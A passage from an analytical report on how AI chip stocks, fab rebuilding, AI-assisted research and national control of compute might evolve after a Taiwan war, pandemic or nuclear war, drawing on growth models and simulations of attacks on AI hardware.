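*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, is more optimistic about data in general. It considers several possible obstacles, such as a need for millions of recorded examples of every job, and concludes that they would slow a period of accelerating AI progress but probably not stop it. Survivors interested mainly in AI research would need fewer kinds of examples than someone trying to automate the whole economy, and their own experiments would supply some of them.

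### Experiments need chips too

A shortage of chips reduces effective compute in two ways. It leaves fewer chips for training, and it slows the search for better methods, because researchers find them partly by running experiments that also need chips.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, express this with a standard equation from the economics of research. If A is the efficiency of methods and E the computation available for experiments, then

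rate of change of A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^m

The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find, and m measures how much extra experiments help. If computation E grows steadily for long enough, the growth rate of efficiency A settles at m/β times the growth rate of E. If computation grows half as fast, so does efficiency in the long run. If computation stops growing, efficiency still improves, but the percentage gain shrinks each year.

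Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, and the computation used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold. Setting both exponents to 1 roughly fits that record. With those exponents and a constant stock of chips, efficiency would grow by the same absolute amount each year. After five years it would be about 7 times its starting level, compared with 525 times if it kept growing 3.5-fold a year.

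Chip failures make the outlook worse. If all the chips survived but 10 per cent a year then failed, effective compute in this version of the model would peak at about 3.7 times its old level after six years and then decline. If only a tenth of the chips survived, effective compute would stay near a tenth of its old level for a year or two, then fall and never recover. Setting both exponents to 0.5 gives a better result but still no recovery from a 90 per cent loss.

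These are calculations from the equation, and the evidence for it is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same methods at different sizes within each family. The length of task that an AI model could complete rose with training computation much as expected. That supports the link between computation and ability, but it doesn't test whether research slows when experiments become scarce.

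Recent progress also fits the model less well. When Whitfill and colleagues wrote, the length of tasks that AI could handle was doubling every seven months. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, although computation is not growing twice as fast. New kinds of training or the use of AI in research may explain the change. Either would mean that chips are not the only limit on research.

### Could AI researchers make up for missing chips?

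Whitfill and colleagues assume that more researchers, human or AI, cannot speed up progress without more computation for experiments. That assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI methods, the improved systems do better research, and progress accelerates on the same hardware.

Supporters of the idea can point to how much research AI models already do. Every gain in efficiency would let the same chips run more AI researchers or better ones, so the supply of research labour could grow without new hardware. Good researchers also waste fewer experiments because they can drop a bad idea after a small test, find errors before a long run begins, and learn more from existing results. Better methods also reduce the computation each experiment needs, an effect that Whitfill and colleagues' equation leaves out because it counts E in physical operations.

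The main difficulty is that AI systems doing research run on the same chips as their experiments. A group with 1,000 accelerators that gave half of them to these systems would have only 500 left to test their ideas. If the important gains appear only at large scale, reasoning from small tests may not replace a large experiment. AI models are also still worse at judging which problems are worth pursuing than at writing code, and a shortage of chips would make that judgement more valuable.

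*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper on international agreements to pause AI, gives an example in which progress depends on both AI researchers and chips. The pace of progress is research productivity multiplied by the square root of research computation, so a developer with a quarter of the chips progresses half as fast. The example starts with an AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Productivity rises tenfold between the two, and the transition takes 18 months if computation doubles every six months.

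Gan's formula gives about 32 months with a constant number of chips and 100 months, or a little over eight years, with a tenth of the chips. Losing 10 per cent of those chips each year would extend that to almost eleven years. Progress continues in every case because the researchers' productivity grows faster than the hardware wears out.

Gan's numbers are illustrative, and the 18 months come from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Survivors would also need a model that had already reached the stage where Gan's example begins. In August 2026, Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, and open-weight models were months behind Claude. Survivors of a catastrophe at the end of 2026 would therefore probably not have such a model, though survivors of one a few years later might.

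For a capable team with a large surviving cluster, growth in effective compute of 30 to 100 per cent a year seems a reasonable guess for the first few years. The upper figure is below most historical estimates because the survivors would have fewer chips for experiments and no larger computers to move to. At those rates they would regain their old level in 1 to 4 years after losing half the chips, and in 4 to 14 years after losing nine tenths. A small group with few experts would probably do worse, though a group whose models could already run most of the research might do much better.

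### A model of attacks on AI hardware

A simulation built in 2026 combines the loss of chips and fabs with research by AI systems. It was designed to test whether the United States or China could stop the other from developing superintelligence by destroying computing hardware. Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

The simulation starts with the effective compute that a country would need to reach a chosen milestone. It takes the growth of the world's computing capacity from a published forecast and divides that capacity among countries and sites using Epoch AI's data. China's share begins at about 14 per cent and falls to 9 per cent by the time of the attack. The AI Futures Project's model of software progress then estimates how much computing capacity improves AI methods. An attack changes the supply of computation, and the delay is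 how much later the country reaches the milestone as a result.

Destroying 50 to 90 per cent of a country's existing chips caused little delay as long as new ones kept arriving. The real stock of chips is growing fast enough to explain this. If the world lost nine tenths of its accelerators at the end of 2026 but production kept growing at its recent pace, new chips would replace the loss in about eight months.

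The longest delay from stopping chip production was nearly ten times as long as the longest from destroying existing chips alone. Losing the fabs early removed most of the computation that the country would have used. Losing them later had less effect because most of the necessary chips were already in data centres.

In another group of scenarios, the attacker destroyed both the chips and the means of making more. This did not increase the longest delay much, but later attacks remained effective because the defender needed new production to replace what it had lost. In the most extreme scenario, the attacker destroyed 90 per cent of the chips, then kept destroying 90 per cent of the new ones as they came into service. Delays grew much longer, partly because each further cut slows research more as the number of remaining chips approaches zero.

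Even so, no simulated attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. Across all the scenarios, the simulation's builder suggests thinking of such attacks as a delay of roughly one to five years.

In the simulation, pooling the surviving hardware almost cancelled the delay from a combined attack on data centres and chip production. The leading company could receive nine tenths of its country's remaining computation, and of any added later, all for research. Before the attack, it had used 37 per cent of its frontier computation to serve customers. When an attack stopped only chip production, pooling could leave the company with more computation than if there had been no attack.

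Gan's formula also shows why losing chips later causes a shorter delay. If nine tenths of the chips disappear at the start of the 18-month journey and no more arrive, the journey takes about 100 months, a delay of nearly seven years. If the same thing happens after 12 months, the last six months of work take about 23 months, a delay of less than a year and a half. Closing the fabs after 12 months without destroying any chips adds only about a month.

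The simulation is a reasonable guide to what would happen if the main fabs were lost, or after a limited war that left both countries functioning. In either case the government could still direct resources to AI, engineers could keep working, and data centres would have electricity. The defending country in the simulation keeps to its original building plans, whatever the cost. The simulation's builder accepts that real attacks would frighten private investors, so the state might have to pay instead.

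The simulation is a poor guide to a general collapse because it removes chips but not power stations, food supplies or experts. It also lets some chip production continue or return, whereas the claim about surviving hardware concerns a period with none. Its short delays late in development depend on AI systems rapidly speeding up research, and survivors with only a good open-weight model might not have that help. For a collapse, the simulated delays are therefore closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

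The simulation's measure of effective compute assumes that methods save the same share of computation at every scale, a weakness that Gundlach and colleagues identified. If the largest savings require large computers, a country that had lost most of its chips would progress more slowly than the simulation indicates.

### The simulation of a Taiwan invasion

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* uses a much simpler program, with two fictional companies from a scenario called *AI 2027*. In May 2025 the American company can do 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations a month and the Chinese company 7.2 × 10²⁵, about a ninth as many. The American company's capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and the Chinese company's grows fivefold. An invasion of Taiwan in March or November 2026, both now past, cuts the American company's supply of new chips by a factor of 18. Each company can also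 take over its domestic rivals' hardware, which multiplies its capacity by 2.5.

The first of the post's two assumptions about research is that monthly progress is proportional to the square root of computation, as in Gan's example. Under this assumption, the American company keeps its lead unless China steals one of its best models. A theft in January 2027 shrinks the lead to eight months if the invasion is in November, or to three months if it is in March.

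In the second case, progress is proportional to computation, so losing chips slows the American company much more. The two companies have done equal amounts of work 41 months after May 2025 if the invasion happens in November, and 37 months after if it happens in March. Whether the United States keeps its lead therefore depends heavily on how much research slows when computation is scarce, which is also the main uncertainty in the recovery formula.

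The program does not model a world without new chips. The American company's supply starts growing again after the initial cut and returns to its earlier level in under two and a half years. Although the post describes both countries as cut off from Taiwan, the Chinese company's supply in the program still grows fivefold a year. If both supplies had stopped for good in November 2026, the American company would have kept about five times as much computation as its rival. China catches up in the second case only because the program keeps adding to its chips.

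## How soon could new chips be made again?

Surviving accelerators would stay decisive until new ones provided more computing power than the old ones still did. That could take years after the first fab reopened, since early output would probably be small. Suppose N is the stock still working when production restarts, P the capacity that fabs then add each year, and λ the failure rate of old and new chips alike. The new chips overtake the old ones after

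ln(1 + λN ÷ P) ÷ λ

years. With 10 million H100e still working and 10 per cent of chips failing each year, this takes about seven years if fabs add 1 million H100e a year, and one year if they add 10 million.

### From design to finished accelerator

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated the industry is at most steps in making an accelerator. The table gives the narrowest supply at each step. The figure for TSMC's share of wafer processing is from Epoch AI.

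| Step | What happens | Narrowest supply |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out billions of transistors with specialised software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA: 74 per cent of the software |
| Lithography | A machine prints circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML: all the machines |
| Wafer processing | A fab builds up the circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon called wafers, then cuts these into dies | TSMC: about 90 per cent of advanced capacity |
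| HBM | Memory makers stack memory dies and wire them together | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron: nearly all of it |
| Packaging | A plant joins the logic die, which does the arithmetic, to its memory | TSMC: about 90 per cent |
| Testing | Machines find faulty chips | Advantest and Teradyne: most of the machines |

Some of these companies also depend on a single supplier. ASML's *Strategic report* reports 5,100 suppliers, but only one, the German company Zeiss, makes the machines' optics. Zeiss can build them at only two sites, both in Germany, and its capacity limits how many machines ASML can make, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*. Each machine takes 22 weeks to build and test, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports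 that the newest type travels in 250 crates and that 250 engineers need six months to assemble it at the fab.

### Building a fab

A large fab can hold 2,000 machines and take 30 to 40 million hours of work to build, equal to a year's work for 15,000 to 20,000 people. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that builds fabs, told an industry meeting that one very large fab in Taiwan took about 20 months. Fabs take 34 months in Europe and 38 in the United States, from design and permits to the first wafers. Blaschitz attributed much of the difference to experience. According to Semiconductor Digest, Taiwanese builders can work from drawings with half the detail a Western crew would need.

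Survivors without those builders should expect the slower times, or longer ones. TSMC's first fab in Arizona took about five years, partly because of labour problems, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*. C. C. Wei's estimate of two to three years for a new fab also excludes the time needed to reach full production. Wei puts that at another one to two years in remarks quoted by SemiWiki, an industry website.

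All these times assume that toolmakers can deliver the machines. Estimates of how long the industry would take to recover from the loss of Taiwan vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report's estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction from a discussion that output would be at the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The two may be compatible, because a rival could match TSMC's technology long before matching its volume.

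Accelerators could recover sooner than the rest of the industry. The four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 per cent of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and most of the rest went into phones and computers. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge fabrication at 92 per cent. If governments gave all of the 8 per cent made elsewhere to AI, accelerator designers would have two thirds of the wafers they used in 2025. Packaging would then limit production, because those four designers used over 90 per cent of the world's capacity for the type of packaging that accelerators need. Engineers would also have to adapt each design to another company's manufacturing process, which usually takes a year or more.

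### Why an undamaged fab could stop

A fab with every machine intact still needs regular deliveries and repairs. In 2025 ASML earned €8.2 billion, a quarter of its sales, from servicing and upgrading machines customers already had. Japanese companies supply much of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, which usually spoils within about a year. Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products supply very pure gases. A fab that lost any of these would have to find a substitute and adjust its process, because small impurities can ruin a whole batch of wafers.

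With so many suppliers, even a small risk to each adds up. If a fab needs 100 inputs it can't replace, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of remaining available, the chance of keeping all 100 is 37 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is less than 1 per cent. But real fabs can replace some inputs, and a country with several idle fabs could strip most of them to keep one going.

Minerals are a less serious problem than China's share of production suggests. China makes 87 per cent of the world's silicon metal, the raw material for wafers, and 99 per cent of its newly produced gallium, which goes into power electronics and optical parts. But Akimitsu points out that neither material is geologically rare. Silicon comes from quartz, and gallium is a by-product of aluminium ore. Other countries could build refineries in a few years, and chips need only small amounts.

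### Assembling accelerators from stored parts

Survivors could produce some accelerators without a working fab if they had stored dies, stored memory and a packaging plant. Huawei has done something close to this.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of American export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* gives a separate, lower estimate of more than 2 million. Chinese buyers also acquired about 13 million stacks of HBM. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the month between the announcement and enforcement of American controls on HBM.

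Physical evidence supports the account. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several samples of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator in 2025, and found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Each 910C needs two dies and eight stacks of HBM, so 2.9 million dies would make about 1.45 million accelerators, and 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.6 million. At 0.7 H100e each, the average for the chips at Horinger, 1.45 million accelerators would equal about a million H100e. Huawei used much of the stockpile in 2025, when it made about 800,000 accelerators of all types. Epoch AI expects the foreign HBM to run out in 2026.

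Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million accelerators in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now expects it to make 1.5 million. Half of those would be a new chip that apparently uses a slower kind of memory, which Chinese factories already make in large numbers. Survivors short of HBM could also use slower memory, although their chips would then generate text more slowly.

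If the fabs closed suddenly, they would leave a larger supply of parts than Huawei's. Fabs finish logic dies about 16 weeks before the accelerators ship, according to Epoch AI. If buyers added about 33 million H100e in 2026, as estimated earlier, 16 weeks of production is about 10 million H100e. Most of these parts would be in Taiwan. After a pandemic, packaging plants could finish the chips when their staff returned, but after an invasion the parts might be lost.

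### Weaker chips from older fabs

The United States, China, South Korea and Ireland all have fabs that can make chips at around the 12- to 14-nanometre level without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. These nanometre figures now describe generations of technology more than actual sizes. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues that new AI chips could use 12- or 7-nanometre processes, for which several manufacturers have ample capacity and few production problems.

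Nvidia's V100, from 2017, shows roughly what a 12-nanometre process can do. TSMC made both the V100 and the H100, and their dies are almost the same size, according to Nvidia's specifications.

| | V100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 12 nanometres | 4 nanometres |
| 16-bit operations per second | 125 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Power | 300 watts | 700 watts |
| Energy per operation | 2.4 picojoules | 0.7 picojoules |
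| Memory | 16 or 32 GB | 80 GB |

At 16-bit precision, the H100 is about eight times as fast as the V100 and uses less than a third as much energy per operation. At 8-bit precision, which the V100's AI circuits cannot use, the H100 is about 16 times as fast as the V100 is at 16 bits.

Suppose survivors with 10 million H100e lost a tenth of them each year and wanted to replace them with chips like the V100. They would need about 8 million new chips a year to match the 16-bit speed of those lost. A wafer has room for about 63 dies of that size. If 60 per cent of the dies worked, one fab processing about 18,000 wafers a month could supply them. That is less than half the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues estimated for SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at the end of 2025.

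Memory would be much harder to find. Each V100 carries four stacks of HBM, so 8 million V100s would need 32 million stacks, two and a half times China's stockpile. They would also draw 2.4 gigawatts, compared with 0.7 for the H100s they replaced. Survivors could use older fabs to avoid the shortage of lithography machines, but they would still be short of HBM and electricity.

A modern design made on a somewhat more advanced process performs much better. Huawei's Ascend 950, which SMIC makes on a 7-nanometre-class process without extreme ultraviolet light, is about half as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic.

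### China's separate industry

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 will equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Without stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 990,000 accelerators, or roughly 500,000 H100e if each is half as powerful as an H100. China has around 4 million H100e in operation, about a tenth of the world's stock. If a tenth of that capacity failed each year, Huawei could roughly replace the loss with Chinese parts.

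The chips are good enough to run large models commercially. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950s. According to DeepSeek's own figures from a two-hour sample, the system typically began answering in 0.28 seconds and produced about 138 tokens a second for each request. The system had already processed and stored most of the text in those requests, which made the work easier.

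Training has been harder. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips. More recently, a team led by Huawei did the later stages of training for a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips*. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028.

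China's chip industry depends partly on foreign suppliers. SMIC prints its advanced chips with older ASML machines, and Chinese fabs use many Japanese and American tools. Patel and colleagues describe Chinese companies rushing to buy years' worth of equipment before new controls took effect. Those reserves, and Chinese toolmakers' copies of foreign machines, might keep the fabs running for some time after imports stopped, though nobody outside the companies seems to know how long.

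### Could surviving AI speed the rebuilding?

If AI could help people build new fabs, the surviving chips would be valuable mainly for what they helped to produce. AI would help mostly with design and with knowledge of how to run a fab.

AI is most promising for chip design because engineers can do nearly all of it on computers. A model could adapt an existing accelerator's design to an older manufacturing process, or simplify it to use whatever memory was available. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* argues that AI also makes it much easier to write the software a new chip needs, which once took a team of 50 engineers several years. AI could help plan the fab too. Blaschitz recommends simulating the fab in detail so that engineers can find mistakes before construction starts.

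Process knowledge would be harder to recover. Companies keep the settings for each of a thousand or more steps secret, so a model trained on public text could describe the general method but not the exact settings. Survivors would have to rediscover much of this information through experiments, and a wafer usually takes two to four months to go through an advanced fab. AI could choose better experiments and find the causes of defects faster, but engineers would still get only three to six full rounds a year. They could learn faster by testing a few steps at a time and running many wafers in parallel.

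AI would help least with physical work, such as polishing mirrors, purifying chemicals, pouring concrete and assembling thousands of machines. Suppose rebuilding would take T years without AI, a share f of that time is design, diagnosis and learning, and AI makes this part k times as fast. If the rest takes as long as before, rebuilding takes

T × (1 − f + f ÷ k)

years. If f is 30 per cent and AI speeds up that part fivefold, a ten-year project takes 7.6 years. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave seven. If f is 60 per cent, the same fivefold gain reduces the total to 5.2 years. Nobody seems to have measured f for chipmaking. Capable robots could speed up the physical work as well, but survivors would need factories to make them.

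Using AI this way would take few chips, since a few thousand H100s could run a hundred copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Saving even one year of rebuilding would be worth far more than the work those chips could otherwise do.

### Ranges for the three catastrophes

The times below are judgements based on the evidence above, not results from a model. They run from the start of the catastrophe and allow for moderate help from AI. "Good accelerators" means chips at least as fast as the H100, made in the hundreds of thousands a year.

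| Catastrophe | First new accelerators of any kind | Good accelerators | Return to the old output |
|---|---|---|---|
| War over Taiwan that spares the other chipmaking countries | No gap | 1 to 4 years | 5 to 12 years |
| Severe pandemic | 3 months to 3 years | 6 months to 6 years | 2 to 15 years |
| Large nuclear war | 2 to 10 years | 8 to 25 years | 15 years to never |

In a war over Taiwan, China would continue making chips at a low level, and factories in the United States and South Korea could make logic dies while they added packaging capacity. If these sources supplied a tenth of the 2026 volume, or 3.3 million H100e a year, new chips would take about eight years to overtake a stock of 40 million, and holders of old chips would keep an advantage during that time even though fabs were running.

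The range for a pandemic is wide because the restart time depends on how many people died and who they were. If most workers returned within a few months, fabs could restart with their machines, recipes and suppliers largely intact. If a third or more of the workforce died, some small suppliers might never reopen, and fabs would have to replace those suppliers' products one by one.

A nuclear war would do the least damage to chipmaking if it spared the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which together make the lithography machines, the optics, much of the photoresist and most of the high-bandwidth memory. Those countries could probably make good accelerators within about a decade if they still had enough food, power and trade. If the war destroyed their industries too, survivors would have to rebuild the toolmakers before they could build a modern fab, and the last working H100s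 might fail before that fab was running.

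## Would leadership pass from chipmakers to those who hold chips?

Chipmakers have great influence over AI because the stock of accelerators grows quickly. At a growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the chips in use today will provide only about 15 per cent of the world's capacity in two years. A country that has a fifth of the world's accelerators now and buys no more will then have 3 per cent, while one that starts with none but gets a fifth of the new chips will have 17 per cent. As long as new chips are being made, whoever decides where they go, whether TSMC, Nvidia or a government that restricts exports, has great power over who leads.

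If the fabs closed, a country with a fifth of the world's accelerators would keep that share as long as chips failed at the same rate everywhere. Others could then overtake it only by acquiring existing chips. Export controls would lose most of their force, because there would be few new chips to withhold. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that, after export controls, the United States' most far-reaching means of regulating AI abroad may be its authority over the American companies that run foreign data centres. That authority extends to chips already installed, so it would probably become more important than export controls.

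Each surviving chip would also become more valuable. A company that loses an H100 today can order a better one. After the fabs closed, it would have to buy from another holder, who could not replace the chip they sold. Where there was electricity to run the chips, holders could ask for fuel, food or military protection in exchange for them.

### How damage can reverse the ranks

A country's usable stock after a catastrophe, as a share of the old world total, is

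h × s × u

where h is its share of the world's capacity beforehand, s the fraction of its chips that survive, and u the fraction of the surviving chips that its people can power, unlock and maintain.

Suppose one country has half of the world's accelerators and loses 99 per cent of them, while another has 1 per cent and loses none. The first is left with 0.5 per cent of the old total, or 200,000 of the 40 million H100e in operation at the end of 2026. The second still has 400,000, so it goes from one fiftieth of the first country's computing power to twice as much.

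The United States would fall behind the Nusajaya campus in Malaysia only if it lost more than 98 per cent of its chips. It has about 29 million H100e, while Nusajaya should have about 490,000 by now. Even a 90 per cent loss would leave the United States with 2.9 million. China has about 4 million H100e and would fall below Nusajaya after losing 88 per cent.

A shortage of electricity could reverse the ranking even if fewer chips were lost. If the Americans had 2.9 million H100e left but could power only a tenth of them, they would be running 290,000, fewer than an undamaged Nusajaya. Nusajaya's lead might not last, because the Americans would have nine spares for every running chip and Nusajaya would have none. If 10 per cent of running chips failed each year, Nusajaya would be down to 290,000 after about five years, and the Americans, replacing failed chips with spares, would have caught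 up without any more power.

### Who would gain in each catastrophe?

In a war that destroyed only the main fabs, today's largest chip holders would gain most. Lawfare reports that most analysts see a narrow American lead over China in AI models, which rests largely on access to better chips from Taiwan. If that supply ended for everyone, the United States would still have about seven times China's stock of chips, most of it held by five companies, and would keep its lead in AI. Taiwan would lose its influence, and Nvidia would too, because few factories could make the chips it designs.

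Chinese factories could slowly overcome the American lead in chips. Suppose both countries lost 10 per cent of their chips a year, the United States made no new ones, and Huawei added 500,000 H100 equivalents a year, about what it could make without foreign memory. China would overtake the United States after about 18 years, or about eight if Huawei added 2 million a year. Some American production would very likely restart before then.

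A large nuclear war could benefit countries outside it. *Trajectories to 2036*, a set of scenarios from 2022, describes a world war that leaves the losing side, or both sides, unable to take advanced AI much further before 2036. It anticipates weapons precise enough to target server farms, scientists and production chains, so countries' ranking in AI might change even in a war that left most cities standing.

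A neutral country could have more chips than any other country and still have too few to train an advanced model. Repeating a training run like DeepSeek V4-Pro's within a year takes the equivalent of at least 3,000 H100 chips, and one like Grok 4's takes at least 160,000. Malaysia could meet both thresholds at a single site. A country with 20,000 chips in dozens of small clusters might meet neither unless it could move or link them.

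After a pandemic, countries' ranking by number of chips might hardly change at first, since nearly all the chips would survive everywhere, but differences in upkeep would eventually matter. If 30 per cent of American chips failed each year for lack of technicians and only 5 per cent of Chinese ones did, China would overtake the United States in six to seven years. Countries with fewer chips could change places sooner because their totals are closer together, and a country that kept the disease out would have an advantage.

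### Who counts as a holder?

If a Chinese developer rents accelerators in Malaysia from an American cloud company, four parties could claim to have the chips. A catastrophe would affect each party's control over them differently.

| Party | What its hold depends on | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese renter | A contract and a network connection | The network fails, or the owner reassigns the machines |
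| American owner | Legal title, passwords and encryption keys | Its headquarters or its remote systems stop working |
| Malaysian government | Police, courts and control of the electricity supply | The state collapses, or a stronger one threatens it |
| Staff and guards at the site | Physical access | They leave, fall ill or lack the passwords |

International law lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory and over what its companies do abroad. To estimate how often these claims overlap, Richardson and colleagues collected public reports on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 per cent of the total investment. Among projects described as having AI applications, the American share of investment was 56 per cent.

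If that last figure applied to today's chips, American companies would run about 4 million of the 7 million H100e outside the United States and China. This estimate is rough because the data end in late 2024, investment is an imperfect measure of computing power, and 36 per cent of investment was in projects with no known operator. Still, a large part of the computing power that neutral countries seem to hold probably depends on American companies.

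Richardson and colleagues calculate that American law could reach about 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity, counting data centres in the United States and those American companies run elsewhere. They stress that control also depends on the power to enforce a legal claim, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. After a nuclear war, Washington might have none of these in Malaysia, where local police could still reach the data centres.

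ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers reserved the highest level of "compute sovereignty" for countries whose data centres are both on their own territory and run by domestically owned cloud companies. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualified.

### What could an absent owner deny?

An owner on another continent could keep survivors from using its data more easily than it could keep them from using its chips.

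Cloud companies manage their machines through a control plane, the software that assigns work and determines who can use what. S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* argues that whoever runs the control plane controls the infrastructure. Parts of the control plane for Amazon's ordinary cloud are in the United States. According to AWS's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1*, account management runs from Virginia, and customers anywhere need a response from there to create a new storage area.

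If an AWS region were cut off from the central system in Virginia, staff who already had access could probably keep existing work going for a while, because each region has its own read-only copy of the records of who has permission to do what. Creating a new role or changing a password requires the central system, as AWS's *Appendix A* explains, so staff might be unable to give the machines to a new user, such as an emergency government.

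Amazon built its European Sovereign Cloud, in the German state of Brandenburg, to avoid this problem, and its design shows how much an ordinary site lacks. It has separate systems for accounts, billing and identity, its own servers for looking up internet addresses, and its own authority for issuing security certificates, according to AWS's *Design approach*. Staff who live in the European Union run it. They also have a copy of the source code they would need to maintain the service in an emergency, according to Amazon's *Built, operated, controlled, and secured in Europe*. The company designed the system to run indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world. A catastrophe would be a much harder test than a cut cable, because hardware would keep failing and new parts would not arrive.

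Even there, some data could be unreadable, because AWS lets customers keep their encryption keys in systems outside AWS. The staff in Brandenburg could not run an American developer's model if the only key to its weights was in California.

The chips themselves seem harder to withhold. In 2025 Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* stated that its GPUs have no mechanism for disabling them remotely. The company's optional monitoring service, announced later that year, can read data from the GPUs but cannot change how they work. Nvidia has a commercial reason to reassure foreign buyers, but nobody seems to have disproved its statement.

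Technicians who took over an ordinary Nvidia server could probably replace its encrypted drives, install free software and have the accelerators working within days, though locked firmware might slow them down. Google's TPUs and Amazon's own chips would be much harder to take over because they depend on their owners' internal systems. In either case, the new holders would gain computing power but not the owner's models, so they would have to use open-weight ones.

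### Why governments would probably step in

Most governments would take control of scarce chips in an emergency. The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan's Semiconductors are Irrelevant* expects Taiwan's government to requisition even TSMC's trucks if China attacks, and quotes a local planner as saying, "In war, there will be no private property." Governments have long taken ships, factories and vehicles in wartime, and a data centre is easier to take than a ship or vehicle because it can't move.

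A government might be able to control chips without seizing them. A large data centre needs as much electricity as a power station produces, so the authority that rationed power could decide which sites ran and what work they did. Pooling chips would also be attractive, since in the simulation of attacks on AI hardware it nearly eliminated the delay the attacks caused. A state would then often control the chips, even if a company still legally owned them.

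A small neutral state might struggle to keep its chips. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 400,000 H100s in these servers would weigh about 6,500 tonnes, which one small cargo ship could carry. A stronger neighbour could demand a share, buy the chips or seize them. It would need somewhere to run them, so it might prefer to leave them in place and insist on access. Having the most chips after a catastrophe could therefore be dangerous for a country without an army or an ally.

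### Would survivors spend scarce power on AI?

People without enough food, clean water or medicine would have good reason to leave the accelerators switched off. Repeating Grok 4's training would take at least 180 megawatts for a year, and hospitals and water pumps would also need that electricity. Engineers who could repair the cooling systems might also be needed to repair sewage plants.

But running a finished model takes far less power. Kimi K3.1 Pro on 32 H100s draws about 48 kilowatts, less than a three-thousandth of what the training project would take. Survivors could use it to help diagnose illnesses, repair unfamiliar machines, rewrite the software of a damaged power grid or plan how to share out food. This help would be most valuable where specialists had died. It would not replace missing drugs, seeds or spare parts, and a wrong answer about a dose could kill someone if no doctor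 was there to check it.

Military fear could push governments further. A government might train stronger models while its people were still hungry if it thought a rival was doing so. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after a war that had killed around 27 million of its people and two years after a famine. But it still had a working state and a large industrial base, and a country without these could not make the same choice.

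Survivors with any chips and power would therefore probably restart existing models early and postpone large training runs. A country that had escaped serious damage could begin those runs years before the others, which would give it a second advantage besides its chips.

### What the chipmakers would keep

A chipmaking country that lost its fabs would keep some of its advantages. Many of its engineers might survive, and some could move to fabs elsewhere. It might also have finished chips awaiting shipment and unfinished ones to package. Most importantly, it would have the best chance of making new accelerators. Once production recovered, perhaps within a few years in the milder cases, the advantage of those who already held chips would shrink.

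The prospect of new chips would have value long before the first one appeared. A holder that expected a Japanese or Dutch company to restart production in eight years would want to be among its first customers. The chipmakers could use AI to help them rebuild, which would take only a few thousand accelerators. A holder with a million could easily lend them that many.

This makes an alliance between holders and makers more likely than a simple transfer of power. The holders would have the stronger position early on, but they would lose perhaps a tenth of their chips each year as the new fab got closer to opening. A sensible holder would therefore bargain early, and might ask for a fixed share of future production in return for computing time now.

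The United States and China have the two largest stocks of accelerators, and both also have chip industries. If both countries survived largely intact, the question of leadership passing from makers to holders would hardly arise, because the main holders would be among those best placed to make more chips.

### Would people matter more than chips?

Survivors might find skilled AI researchers scarcer than hardware. *If Anyone Builds It* puts the number of people who can improve AI algorithms in the hundreds or low thousands, though it acknowledges that other ways of counting give much larger numbers. If the low figure is right, a few dozen of them could be worth more to a country than another 100,000 chips.

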